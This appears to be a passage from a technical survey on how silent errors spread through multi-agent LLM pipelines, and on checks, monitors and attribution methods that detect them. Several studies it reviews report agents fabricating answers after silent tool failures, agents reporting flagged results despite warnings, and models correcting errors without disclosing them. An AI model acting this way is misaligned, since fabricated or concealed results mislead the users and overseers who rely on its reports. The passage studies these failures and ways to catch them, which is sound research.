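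An old error can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger and number each record, with reasoning switched off. The model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then added 10 to one number in the model's earlier output. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the false value and never corrected it. Each later step still added one correctly, so checking those steps individually would have found no error, even though every later number was too high by 10.

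A reminder of the true count before each message brought all 20 runs back to the correct number within two steps. The reminder came from a program that had the correct count, so a pipeline would need its own reliable record to do the same. Irrelevant text could also start the problem. When Serval inserted a block of it before each record, the counter failed in every run, but the text had no clear effect on how the model processed the current record.

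Removing an error from the history before a model continues can backfire if the error has already changed a file or a database. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that look up values and enter them in a grid, such as a weekly plan. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that agents declared finished, the grid contained a wrong value that a tool had confirmed was entered successfully.

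Pakhomov and colleagues froze 319 runs after such an error and let GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue them. When a note identified the error and gave the correct value, 66% of upcoming entries ended up right, compared with 51% after an uninformative note of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the history to show that the agent had entered the correct value in the first place, 44% ended up right, compared with 50% when they left the history alone. The rewritten history hid the fact that the grid still needed repair. The two edits also differed in who appeared to supply the value and where it appeared, so truthfulness may not explain the whole difference in their effects.

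A second environment gave a similar result for database changes. When a change had not taken effect, task success was 28% after a false confirmation and 45% after a truthful failure message.

### How a false figure becomes part of a story

The errors discussed so far kept the same form from step to step. In many pipelines, however, each stage rewrites what it receives, so a number may become a growth rate and then an explanation. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, examines whether this rewriting makes errors harder to detect.

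The pipeline had four agents. A Researcher extracted figures from company filings, an Analyst calculated changes and ratios, a Writer produced a short report, and a Reviewer checked it for consistency without seeing the filings. After the Researcher's stage, a program altered 346 figures across 140 questions. It shifted amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

Singh and Pawar give an example in which a false figure puts Boeing's production costs at $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The Analyst uses the figure to calculate an 8.3% increase, the Writer attributes the increase to supply-chain problems, and the Reviewer approves the reasoning. The false figure, the only claim that anyone could have looked up directly, is now part of a plausible explanation of why costs rose.

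Two detectors checked the output of every stage. GPT-4o audited it without access to the correct answers, and an ordinary program compared its numbers with known values.

| Output examined | GPT-4o judge | Number matcher | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

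More than half of the judge's decline came at the first handoff, where raw figures became calculated ones. The Reviewer, which only edited the text, made little difference.

The decline may overstate how well the errors were hidden. The detection rates cover all 346 altered figures, including any that a Writer left out of its report and a detector therefore could not flag. In a second version of the pipeline, which had no checks, about 39% of the altered figures were missing from the final report. Some of the "undetected" errors may therefore have been harmless omissions, although a growth rate calculated from a false figure can remain after the figure itself is gone.

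### Checks at every handoff or only at the end

Singh and Pawar used this second version, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, to compare where to put checks. Without any check, 60.7% of the false figures survived into the final report. With a check at the end, 58.4% survived, and with a check, or gate, at each of the three handoffs, 16.2% did.

The gates had an advantage besides timing, because each one marked false values and passed corrections to the next agent, while the end check could only detect errors. The end check could not reduce the number of errors that survived, so the 2.3-point difference between it and no check is probably due to chance. A final check that could withhold the report or send it back might do much better. The experiment still shows that early checks with corrections can remove many errors.

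To predict survival, Singh and Pawar multiply the gates' miss rates. The gates flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the 346 false figures, so if their misses were independent, the share that escaped all three would be

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 0.106

or 10.6%. In fact 23.1% escaped, barely less than the 24.6% that got past the first gate alone. Independent later gates would have caught 57% of what the first one missed, but they caught only about 6%.

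All three gates used the same matching method, so if the first gate mishandled a number because of its unit or format, the others probably did too. The later gates mostly flagged figures that had been flagged before. At least 50.2 of the second gate's 51.7 points came from figures that the first gate had flagged and the Analyst had kept. The gates' rates therefore don't measure the chance of catching a new error at each handoff, and multiplying them wouldn't show how many errors would survive in a longer pipeline.

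The later gates may still have been useful as repeated warnings. With gates, 70.2% of the false figures remained in the Analyst's output, 24.6% in the Writer's and 16.2% in the final report. Without gates, the shares were 92.2%, 65.9% and 60.7%. Singh and Pawar recommend investing in the first gate before the others, which is plausible, but they did not test a pipeline with only that gate.

Only 24.6% of the false figures were still present at the third gate, so its 10.7% detection rate does not support Singh and Pawar's conclusion that nearly 90% of errors are undetectable once they are part of a narrative. If the gate flagged only figures that were still present, it caught about 43% of them.

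The gates also had an advantage that a deployed pipeline would lack. In the detection experiment, the number matcher checked numbers against the dataset's correct answers, passages of evidence from the filings, and the Researcher's output before the program altered it. Singh and Pawar list these references only for that experiment, but they describe the gates as the same kind of matcher and judge the gates' false alarms against known correct values. A company would not have the correct answers in advance, or an undamaged copy of its own faulty output. It might have the original filings, but its checker would first have to find the right figure in them.

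Singh and Pawar treat the matcher as a theoretical ceiling and the GPT-4o judge as the realistic case. The strongest judge they tried, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 87.0% of the false figures in the Researcher's output. Judges found altered percentages more easily than altered dollar amounts, because a cost that is 13% too high can still look normal for a large company. Smaller errors, which the study did not test, would presumably be even harder to detect.

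Contrary to O'Reilly's arithmetic, catching an error did not always lead to repairing it. The gates flagged 76.9% of the false figures, but the pipeline corrected only 54.0%. In 87 of 266 interventions, the false value disappeared without a correct one replacing it. A missing number is usually better than a false one, but it can leave an unexplained gap in the report.

### What a later stage can rebuild

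The Reviewer in the financial pipeline could check only whether the report was consistent with itself. *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when later stages can also see the original problem. Re-derivability is how much of the information a stage needs can be rebuilt from that problem. For example, the report-writing stage of the sales pipeline can recalculate a total if it also receives the complete table, but not if it receives only the total.

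Bu and colleagues built a pipeline for arithmetic word problems in which one stage extracted the facts and three later stages set up the calculation, carried it out and formatted the answer. In the strict version, each later stage saw only the output of the stage before it. The researchers put a false intermediate step and a wrong answer into the first stage's output, and varied how many of the later stages also saw the original problem, from none to all three. They tested four models on the same 120 problems.

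| Model | One direct call | Strict, no fault | Strict, fault | Problem shown to all, no fault | Problem shown to all, fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 83.3% | 56.7% | 20.8% | 86.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.7% | 69.2% | 20.0% | 80.8% | 57.5% |
| Phi-4 | 77.5% | 83.3% | 19.2% | 82.5% | 58.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 38.3% | 36.7% |

Showing the problem again to every stage after the fault raised accuracy by 23.3 to 39.2 percentage points. For Qwen3-14B, most of the gain came from the stage immediately after the fault. Showing the problem to that stage alone raised accuracy from 20.8% to 53.3% and added about 60 tokens to a run of roughly 918. Showing it to the next stage as well raised accuracy to 60.0%, and including the last stage did not raise it further.

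The table also gives a strong reason not to split the task at all. Even without a fault, one direct call to the model beat the strict pipeline on three of the four models. The pipeline did better on the fourth, Phi-4, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. A strict handoff loses information even when every stage works as intended, and showing the problem again restores some of it.

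This complicates the claim that re-derivability determines how much harm a fault does. For Qwen3-14B, showing the problem again improved the undamaged pipeline by 30.0 points and the faulty one by 39.2. Only the 9.2-point difference is specific to the fault, and its confidence interval includes zero. The fault did no detectable harm on Llama-3.1-8B, so that model's gain seems to come mainly from undoing the harm of the split. The evidence for a fault-specific benefit is clearer for Qwen3-8B (25.8 points) and Phi-4 (40.0 points). This benefit also appeared on all four models in a three-stage pipeline that lost less information.

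Extra text might have helped for reasons unrelated to its content. Bu and colleagues tested this by replacing some or all of the problem's words with blanks, which kept the number of word positions the same. For Qwen3-14B, accuracy under the fault was 22% of an undamaged pipeline's with every word blanked and 69% with every word visible, where the undamaged pipeline's later stages received the whole problem. This ratio also rose with the share of visible words on the other models. On Phi-4, the blanked prompt was slightly longer than the complete one and still gave worse results, so prompt length can't explain the gain.

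Passing on the whole transcript of earlier outputs doesn't let a later stage catch this kind of error. Suppose a problem involves 1,728 pens, but the first stage writes 1,278. The second stage puts 1,278 into its equation, and the third multiplies it by the price. A final stage that reads all three outputs sees the same number three times, which makes it look well supported. But every copy comes from the first stage's mistake, and the transcript contains nothing that would reveal it.

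In Bu and colleagues' experiment, the full-history version gave later stages every earlier output but not the original problem. Adding the problem to that history improved accuracy with the fault present on all four models. When the later stages already had the problem, adding the history made no detectable difference on three models and lowered accuracy by 7.5 points on Llama-3.1-8B. Common agent frameworks such as AutoGen and ChatDev pass on both the task and earlier messages, so they lose less information than the strict pipeline.

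The same principle applies to a stage that inspects other stages' work. Under the fault, accuracy was 36 to 61 points higher with an inspector given the problem than with one without it. On both Qwen models, the inspector without the problem changed no answers from wrong to right or from right to wrong. In pipelines with no fault, that inspector lowered accuracy by 19.2 points on Phi-4 and 13.3 on Llama-3.1-8B, apparently by changing correct answers to wrong ones.

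These results come from small open models with reasoning switched off, and the main experiment used one type of fault in one set of arithmetic problems. Larger models that reason before answering may notice more contradictions, or lose less accuracy when the task is split. Bu and colleagues also tested six kinds of reasoning problem outside mathematics. Accuracy collapsed and recovered on tasks that required tracking a changing state, but barely changed on yes-or-no questions, where a wrong intermediate step is less likely to change the answer. They set their analysis plan after seeing the average results, and they label everything except the main comparison and the word-blanking test as exploratory.

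In all these tests, the original problem was intact and short enough to repeat at every stage. The sales pipeline might not have that advantage, because querying the same database again would hit the same limit on reply size.

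## Which methods detect corruption that no component reports?

A check can find silent corruption only by comparing an output with something else. Existing checks compare it with a required format, the tools' responses, a second calculation, an independent source, a model's assessment or a typical run. A deployed pipeline has no ground truth to compare with, and every substitute leaves some errors undetected. The table shows this for the sales pipeline and its false total of $32,000.

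| Compared with | Error it would catch | Error it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| A schema | A total written in words where a number belongs | Any wrong number in the right format |
| The tool outputs | A total with no basis in any reply | $32,000 calculated from half the rows |
| A recomputation | A mistake in the addition | The same $32,000 |
| An independent source | The missing $16,750 | An error that the source shares |
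| A model's judgement | A total of $32 for a large company | A plausible total |
| The run's normal behaviour | A sudden switch to irrelevant data | A half table that looks like any other table |

### Required formats and steps

A schema describes what a message must contain, for example a field named "total" that holds a number. Checking a reply against its schema takes little compute and catches output that the next stage could not process. *AgentFixer* (Mulian, Galanti and colleagues, 2026) attributes nearly 38% of task failures in production agent systems to such parsing problems. Many of these problems would be noticed without a schema check, because the next program stops when it cannot read its input. The check does not catch a wrong number in the right field.

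Format checks can also raise too many alarms to investigate. Mulian and colleagues applied fifteen checks, most of which use a language model, to an IBM agent system's work on 24 tasks. The checks flagged between 64% and 88% of the model calls. Many of the flagged deviations did no harm, because language models often adapt to small format errors.

Checking the request can be more useful than checking the reply. SilentGuard, from *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, rejects any request with a parameter that isn't on the web service's published list. Without such a check, 10 of 15 public research services ignored a misnamed filter and returned a success code with the count for all records. One returned 2,921,148 instead of the correct 4,225.

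The researchers then gave agents documentation for nine of these services with one filter name slightly wrong. Without a guard, seven open models reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. The parameter check alone reduced this to 21.0% and raised correct answers from 3.5% to 70.8%, because the rejection exposed a fault that the agent could then fix. The check did not help when the documentation gave a valid parameter name with the wrong date format, and every answer in that test was wrong.

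If no official schema exists, a program can learn rules, such as "a price is always positive", from correct replies. In the same study, learned rules flagged 3.5% of runs with a wrong count and 6.2% of fault-free runs, so a flag did not indicate an error.

Rules can check an agent's procedure as well as its output format. The detector in *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that extract values from technical datasheets, checks whether an agent used the tools its task requires. It found every planted failure on three models, but the researchers had planted those failures by withholding the same tools the detector checks for. It would miss an agent that used the required tools on the wrong document.

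### Grounding and recomputation in RetryRealistic's Monitor

A grounding check tests whether the claims in an answer appear in the tool outputs. Kaynar and colleagues included one in their Monitor, which they tested in RetryRealistic, their environment of deliberately broken tools. The Monitor combines ordinary code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents it monitors. Once an error message appears in a run, the model reviews every later step and can send the agent up to five hints, such as a suggestion to stop repeating a call that will never succeed.

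When the agent submits its final answer, the Monitor can apply four checks:

1. **Grounding.** A program extracts the main values that the answer asserts and searches the tool outputs for them. It objects if none of them appears anywhere.
2. **Restatement.** If the answer contains no value to check, the program asks the agent to state its result again and checks the new version.
3. **Recomputation.** For a sum, average or count, the program repeats the calculation on the rows that the tools returned and objects if the result differs.
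4. **Drift.** For the remaining answers, the model judges whether the agent has answered a different question from the one in the task.

Recomputation happens before the grounding check can reject an answer, because a correct total often doesn't appear in any tool output. A veto is only a request for revision. The agent receives an explanation and may resubmit once, so it can still defend a correct answer that was vetoed.

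| Share of faulted runs | No Monitor | Without the drift check | Full Monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabrication | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |
| Fabrication on partial success only | 38.3% | 40.7% | 32.1% |

Overall, the full Monitor increased correct answers and reduced fabrication. The weakest agents gained most, with correct answers rising from 19% to 39% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 33% to 55% for Llama-3.1-70B. For Claude Haiku 4.5, correct answers fell by 5.7 points and fabrication fell by 6.9 points. Some of the overall gain may come from a stronger model's hints during the run, because the comparison does not separate their effect from that of the checks at the end. The recomputation step also misread some tasks, such as those that asked for a converted total, and vetoed correct answers, so a better version might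 improve the results further.

The Monitor helped least on partial success, the fault behind the $32,000 total. Its supervising model relies on error messages, and this fault produces none. The Monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-success runs. Recomputation also gives $32,000, because it adds up the same half of the table. The answer then passes the grounding check because it matches the recomputed total, even though $32,000 appears in none of the rows. It also passes the drift check, because the agent did answer the question in the task.

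The grounding rule has other gaps. It flags an answer only if none of the main values appears in the tool outputs, so an answer with one genuine figure and two invented ones passes. A figure can also appear in the tool outputs with a different meaning, as when 2025 is a year in the table and a number of units in the answer. Mulian and colleagues check in the other direction, with a program that takes the details a model received and searches its output for shortened or altered versions. This would catch a figure that the model miscopies, but not a false figure that it copies accurately.

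### Completeness checks and independent sources

Detecting a truncated table requires a figure that the truncation did not affect. One possibility is the expected number of rows. Another is a control total, which is the sum of a column calculated where the data are still complete. Suppose the full sales table has 12 rows:

| | Received | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | 6 | 12 |
| Sum of the amounts | $32,000 | $48,750 |

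Either mismatch is enough reason to withhold the report. The pipeline can get both expected figures with a query that counts the rows and adds the amounts in the database. That query returns a single row, so a cap on reply size would not truncate it. RetryRealistic's Monitor has no completeness check, so its results give no estimate of how many fabrications such a check would have prevented.

The row count and the control total catch different errors. A row count misses a changed amount in a complete table, which the partial-success fault could cause by rescaling numbers in web-service replies. A control total catches changed amounts unless they cancel out, but it misses two swapped product names. Neither check detects the error if the agent queried the wrong month, because the expected figures would also describe that month. A sale recorded between the two queries would cause a false alarm.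 If the program takes the expected count from the truncated reply, the two counts will always match even though rows are missing.

Incomplete replies are common enough to justify checking for them. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement* found that 6 of 14 public services returned fewer records than requested, with a success code, when a request exceeded their page limit. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited 15 scientific tools and confirmed 91 silent failures. Missing data or fields were especially common. Of the 91 failures, 52 arose in the web service and 25 in the wrapper code that connects it to the agent.

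SilentGuard checks that a list of records is as long as the total the service reports, that no record appears twice, and that every record meets the filter. On faults that the designers had not planned for, using all its checks cut wrong lists from 37.8% to 11.5% of runs, but also cut correct lists from 56.7% to 7.1%. About 81% of runs ended without a list, which is a poor trade-off unless a wrong list does serious harm.

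An independent source can also be a separate collection of documents. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG* (Mishra, 2026) describes a checking agent that runs on a different model from the main agent. It receives only the original question and the claim, and searches a frozen copy of Wikipedia instead of the main agent's document index. This keeps a false document in the main index from influencing both agents, though two models can still make the same mistake. The source must also contain the fact in question, so Wikipedia can't be used to check a company's sales for last month, for example.

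### Queries whose answers must agree

When no expected total is available, a program can ask the same source several related questions and test whether the answers fit together. Suppose a catalogue contains 250 tumour samples, and 150 of them passed quality control. The samples that passed and those that did not must add up to all tumour samples:

N(tumour and passed) + N(tumour and not passed) = N(tumour)

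150 + 100 = 250

If the service ignores the quality filter, all three replies are 250, and 250 + 250 does not equal 250. This contradiction shows, without any ground truth, that the service did not answer correctly. In a benchmark of 36 counting tasks with six types of fault, unguarded agents reported wrong counts in 74.0% of faulted runs. With SilentGuard, which withholds counts that fail this test, wrong answers fell to 1.7%. Correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%, because the test can detect a wrong count but not correct it.

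The test misses errors that keep the sum intact. If the service treats "passed provisionally" as "passed", it might return 170, 80 and 250, which still add up. The test can also miss cases where the agent queries the wrong thing, because the answers can still be consistent. When the researchers replayed 60 wrong answers that had got past SilentGuard's other checks on live services, this test would have caught only 8. In 14 cases the agent had dropped one of the conditions, and in 38 it had written a different query whose answers agreed with one another.

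The test can also raise false alarms. If ten tumour samples have no recorded quality status, the count of 150 may be right even though the two groups do not add up to 250. A test can also fail because the service is faulty, even when the reported count is correct. When one fault made a simulated service skip records with tied values, the test failed on all 36 counts, but 27 of them were correct.

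### Model judges

A language model can read an answer and judge whether it looks right. In an early version of the Monitor, a model decided whether each final answer was a fabrication. It vetoed 118 answers, of which 39 were correct and 46 were wrong. Kaynar and colleagues explain that the model was judging correctness it could not verify, so they moved most of the work to code.

*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement* shows how much a judge depends on evidence. The same judge, gpt-oss-120b, assessed counts with and without the results of the consistency queries. Either the agent received the verdict as advice, or the surrounding software used it to block the count.

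| Wrong answers in faulted runs | Judge advises | Judge blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Without the query results | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| With the query results | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Without a judge, 74.0% of answers were wrong. A judge without evidence therefore changed little, even when it could block answers, because a wrong count looks no different from a correct one. When given the query results, the judge flagged 82.4% of faulted runs and 13.9% of fault-free ones. When its verdict was only advisory, the agents still reported the flagged count in 77.4% of flagged runs.

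After a plain warning from the consistency test, the agents' average stated confidence was 0.43, compared with 1.00 in fault-free runs, so they had not simply overlooked the problem. Wrong answers after such a warning fell from 70.1% to 18.2% when the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined". With that option, the rate ranged from 0% to 59% across models, so blocking was more dependable than letting agents abstain.

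Warning a model in advance can help if it has some way to notice the error. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes earlier experiments by Sun and colleagues in which models often accepted wrong results from a faulty calculator or during planning tasks, but detected more of them after reading a short disclaimer. A model can roughly estimate a sum, but not how many records in an unfamiliar catalogue meet two conditions, and in SilentGuard's tests a checklist in the prompt reduced wrong answers only from 74.0% to 72.3%.

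Model judges agree with each other much more often when they have the correct answer. Kaynar and colleagues asked two Claude models to sort 216 runs into categories of behaviour, such as repeated retries or drift. The models agreed on 67% of runs, with a kappa of 0.58, a measure that corrects agreement for chance. When they compared the final answers with the ground truth, they agreed on 94%, with a kappa of 0.91. It is therefore safer to rely on a model as a grader in an experiment, where the correct answer is known, than as a detector in a deployed pipeline, where it usually isn't.

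### Confidence and drift across a run

A detector can also compare each stage with earlier stages or with normal runs. Ordinary software monitoring does this with logs, but Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent System Operations* that conventional log analysis misses agent-specific failures such as an invented plan. To catch these failures, a detector has to examine the text that passes between stages.

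Mishra's framework, CHARM, monitors a pipeline that answers questions from retrieved documents. After each stage, it calculates three scores. One reflects how poorly the retrieved evidence supports the stage's output. Another reflects how far the text has moved in meaning since earlier stages, based on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The last reflects an unexplained rise in the model's confidence. CHARM combines them as follows:

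alarm score = 0.4 × lack of support + 0.4 × shift in meaning + 0.2 × rise in confidence

It stops the pipeline when the alarm score reaches 0.55.

The confidence score is meant to detect uncertainty that disappears between stages, as when one stage writes "possibly 2019" and the next treats 2019 as a fact. The monitor keeps a running average of confidence, with a starting value of 0.5 that is weighted as four observations, and flags any stage whose confidence exceeds the average by more than 0.15. If the first stage has a confidence of 0.6, the average becomes (4 × 0.5 + 0.6)/5 = 0.52. If the next stage has a confidence of 0.9, the monitor flags it because it is 0.38 above the average.

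By the same formula, a run with a steady confidence of 0.9 would be flagged at all five stages, even though its confidence never rises. This is hard to reconcile with the reported false-alarm rate of 3.9% for the confidence monitor alone. Either the program differs from the published formula, or the confidence values in the experiment were much lower than 0.9.

Mishra reports that CHARM caught 89.4% of 1,500 injected errors within one stage of their introduction, with false alarms on 5.3% of clean runs. SelfCheckGPT, which examines only the final output, caught 24.3%. Asking the agent to review its own final answer caught 12.8% and raised false alarms on 14.5% of clean runs. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, the confidence monitor alone caught 38.3% and the complete system caught 92.5%. Uncertainty is therefore useful alongside the other scores but a poor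 detector by itself.

The injected errors may have been easier to find than natural ones. Many came from false documents or misleading hints, which Mishra acknowledges are distinguishable in meaning by design. When similar but incorrect documents accompanied the right one, detection fell from 91.2% to 84.1% and false alarms rose to 7.8%. CHARM flagged 38 of 50 natural failures, and the 12 it missed arose at the final stage. The false-alarm rate is slightly uncertain because Mishra reports 500 clean runs, but the sets listed add up to 600.

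Another approach borrows from the Kalman filter, a method that tracks a moving object by predicting the next measurement and comparing the prediction with what arrives. Or (2026), in *Kalman-Inspired Runtime Stability and Recovery in Hybrid Reasoning Systems*, applies the idea to an agent that searches HotpotQA's documents over 30 steps. The controller represents the agent's expectation and each retrieved passage as embeddings and calculates

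surprise = 1 − cosine similarity of expectation and passage

Cosine similarity is close to 1 when two texts have nearly the same meaning. The controller squares the surprise, scales it by its normal size and averages the result over the last three steps to get a drift score. It raises an alarm if this score exceeds the 95th percentile of scores from undisturbed runs.

From step 5 onward, the search tool silently ran a query from a different question, so the agent received genuine but irrelevant passages. The controller detected instability in 79% of 120 episodes, on average 7.8 steps after the fault began. An agent without the controller crossed the threshold in only 7% of episodes. That agent adapted to the irrelevant passages, which reduced its surprise while it moved further from its original task. A low drift score therefore shows that the agent's expectations fit the evidence it receives,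 but the evidence or the answer may still be wrong.

Detection rarely led to recovery. The drift score returned to an acceptable level in 3% of detected cases, or about three episodes, and an acceptable score did not mean that the answer was correct. The detection rate also depended on the recovery settings, reaching 100% when the controller could no longer return to an earlier state. The results include no false-alarm rate. About 5% of normal drift scores might exceed the threshold, and each episode has up to 28 scores, so the share of normal episodes with at least one alarm could be much higher than 5%.

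Both systems would probably miss the truncation in the sales table. The remaining rows are on the expected subject and support the total, and the missing half leaves no abrupt change in the text.

### How many alarms are real?

The value of an alarm depends on how common corruption is. If p is the share of corrupted outputs, d the share of these that a check detects, and f its false-alarm rate on sound outputs, then

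share of alarms that are real = p × d ÷ [p × d + (1 − p) × f]

Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 outputs, 5% of which are corrupted. A check that catches 80% of corrupted outputs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones would flag, on average, 40 corrupted outputs and 47.5 sound ones, so only about 46% of the flagged outputs would be corrupted. If 1% of all outputs were corrupted, that share would fall to 14%.

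The check is still useful because about 1.1% of the outputs that pass it are corrupted, compared with 5% without the check. But someone has to investigate the alarms, and a team that finds more than half of them false may start to ignore them.

Experiments with many injected faults make alarms look more reliable than they would be in normal use. CHARM's evaluation injected an error into three quarters of its runs, and at its reported detection and false-alarm rates, about 98% of alarms would have been real. If only 5% of outputs were corrupted, the same rates would make 47% of alarms real. The judge with access to SilentGuard's query results had a higher false-alarm rate of 13.9%, so only 24% of its alarms would be real at that 5% level.

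False alarms also accumulate when a pipeline has a check at every handoff. If ten checks each have an independent false-alarm rate of 5%, 40% of sound runs will trigger at least one false alarm. Checks based on exact arithmetic should raise fewer, but showing that their rate is low still takes a large test. The count test raised no false alarms on 49 correct answers from live services, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

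### Tracing a failure to its step

After a real alarm, someone has to find where the error entered. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error causes the failure. Step accuracy is the share of runs in which a method identifies that step. Agent accuracy is the share in which it identifies the agent that made the error, which is easier because one agent may take many steps in a run.

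Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems, each labeled with the agent and step responsible for the failure. *DeFA* (2026) reports results for a simple method in which a language model checks a run step by step. Depending on the model, the method identified the right agent in 41% to 47% of runs and the exact step in 22% to 27%. It came within one step in about 42% of runs and within three steps in about 60%. This can help a person search a long log, but an orchestrator that automatically restarted a run at the identified step would often keep the error, because any prediction that is too late leaves the corrupted step in place.

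Later methods train specialised models. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes AgenTracer, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on about 2,500 failed runs with labelled steps. *StepFinder* (2026) uses a language model only to encode the text of each step, then scores how unusual the step is within the run's sequence. It reports significantly better results on Who&When, at lower cost, than earlier methods based on language models. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also reports progress in finding the exact step, but every method it compared was much less accurate at identifying the faulty step than the responsible agent. Mulian and colleagues cite an accuracy of only about 11% for strong models on TRAIL, another collection of labelled agent runs.

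Labels are a weakness of this research because people may disagree about which of several mistakes was decisive. Who&When Pro, which *ReCast* (2026) describes, avoids much of this problem. Its creators injected one error into each successful run and kept only the runs that then failed, which gave them 12,326 failed runs with a known decisive step. Injected errors may still differ from natural ones, so *BLADE* (2026) tests attribution on both kinds. It also withholds the correct answers, which a deployed pipeline would not have.

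All these benchmarks include only runs known to have failed, so their accuracy figures do not show whether a method could recognise a sound run. Attribution can therefore follow detection but cannot replace it.

Comparing a failed run with a successful run of the same task can make the error easier to find. Mulian and colleagues formed 26 pairs of runs in which one model had succeeded and another had failed. They had GPT-4o explain each failure from the failed run alone and from both runs. They judged the explanation from both runs to be better in 12 pairs and about equal in the other 14. In one case, an agent had to check whether anyone had answered a customer's question about a T-shirt. From the failed run alone, GPT-4o blamed an agent that had produced no output. With both runs, it found that the planner had looked for product reviews instead of replies to the question. This method suits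 debugging better than detection during a run, because once a successful run has been identified, the right answer is already available.

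## Do agents repair their own silent errors?

An agent can see its own earlier steps, so it might find and repair an error that no separate check has caught. It would need to notice the error, fix it and tell the user, but it may do only some of these. For example, it might correct a wrong booking without telling the user, or admit the mistake and leave the booking as it is. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) splits the repair itself into detecting an error, locating it and producing a corrected solution.

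Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods from 2023, had a language model criticise its own output and try again, and both were reported to improve results. Reflexion also used feedback on the earlier attempt. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (ICLR 2024), Huang and colleagues found that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes made it worse. These findings are compatible because a model can use a failed program test to recognise that its answer is wrong, but a silent error produces no such signal.

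A stronger model does not necessarily repair a larger share of its errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper's explanation is that strong models avoid the easy mistakes, so their remaining errors are harder to fix.

### Correcting others but not oneself

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models miss errors because they lack the knowledge to correct them. He put the same wrong answer either into the user's message or into the model's own unfinished reply, then let the model continue. If the model corrects the user but not itself, it must have had the knowledge it needed. He calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

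blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after an error in its own reply ÷ accuracy after the same error in the user's message)

For example, one version of Llama-3.1-8B correctly solved 55.6% of school math problems when the error was in the user's message and 36.3% when it was in the model's own reply. Its blind spot was therefore 1 − 0.363/0.556, or about 35%. A blind spot of 100% would mean that the model never recovered from its own errors.

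The average blind spot was 64.5% across 14 open models that do not reason before answering, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, which Tsui attributes partly to their training data. In ordinary collections of example answers, most examples contain no words like "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the median example contains between 30 and 170 such words.

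Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% without any training. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy rose from 56.7% to 90.2%, nearly matching the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. But every answer in this test was wrong, while a deployed agent would face both right and wrong answers, so the result does not show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct one.

The blind spot was also measured on errors that Tsui had inserted. When he showed models errors that they had made themselves and left uncorrected, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them in the user's message. The models could therefore have corrected at least that share, and possibly more. Tsui suggests that passing one agent's output to another may partly solve the problem, but if the second agent runs on the same model, it may miss most of the same errors.

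Reasoning models can also recover without showing it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an experiment that inserted errors into models' written reasoning. On school mathematics problems, R1 models left the error in the text but still gave the correct final answer in 55% to 78% of cases, and they openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B openly backtracked and recovered in 42.7% of cases on the same kind of problem and in 81.9% on harder ones. A hidden correction is enough if the next stage uses only the answer, but a stage that also reads the reasoning would receive the false step.

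### SecondChance: continuing after a real error

An agent can do damage that correcting its answer does not undo. For example, an agent that enabled roaming on the wrong phone line has to turn roaming off again. Dokme and colleagues built SecondChance to test such repairs on errors that agents had made themselves.

The researchers had ten open-weight models attempt 487 tasks from three existing benchmarks. τ²-bench covers telephone and banking services with a simulated customer, BFCL uses scripted requests that change stored data, and AppWorld covers personal applications such as payments. A program compared the changes made in 4,568 attempts with reference solutions and flagged 1,886 possible errors. The researchers selected 129 of these using a fixed procedure that balanced the kinds of error and did not consider how any model later recovered.

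Each selected error became a checkpoint, a saved copy of the conversation and the stored data immediately after the mistake. Other models could then continue from exactly the same situation. The ten open-weight models ran on all 129 checkpoints, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol ran on the 75 from τ²-bench and BFCL. With four levels of help, this gives

(10 × 129 + 2 × 75) × 4 = 5,760 continuations

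The first level gave no help. The second added a notice that an earlier action was a mistake, and the third also identified the action. The fourth added repair guidance. This guidance described the damage, gave a tested way to undo it if one existed, and explained when to involve the user.

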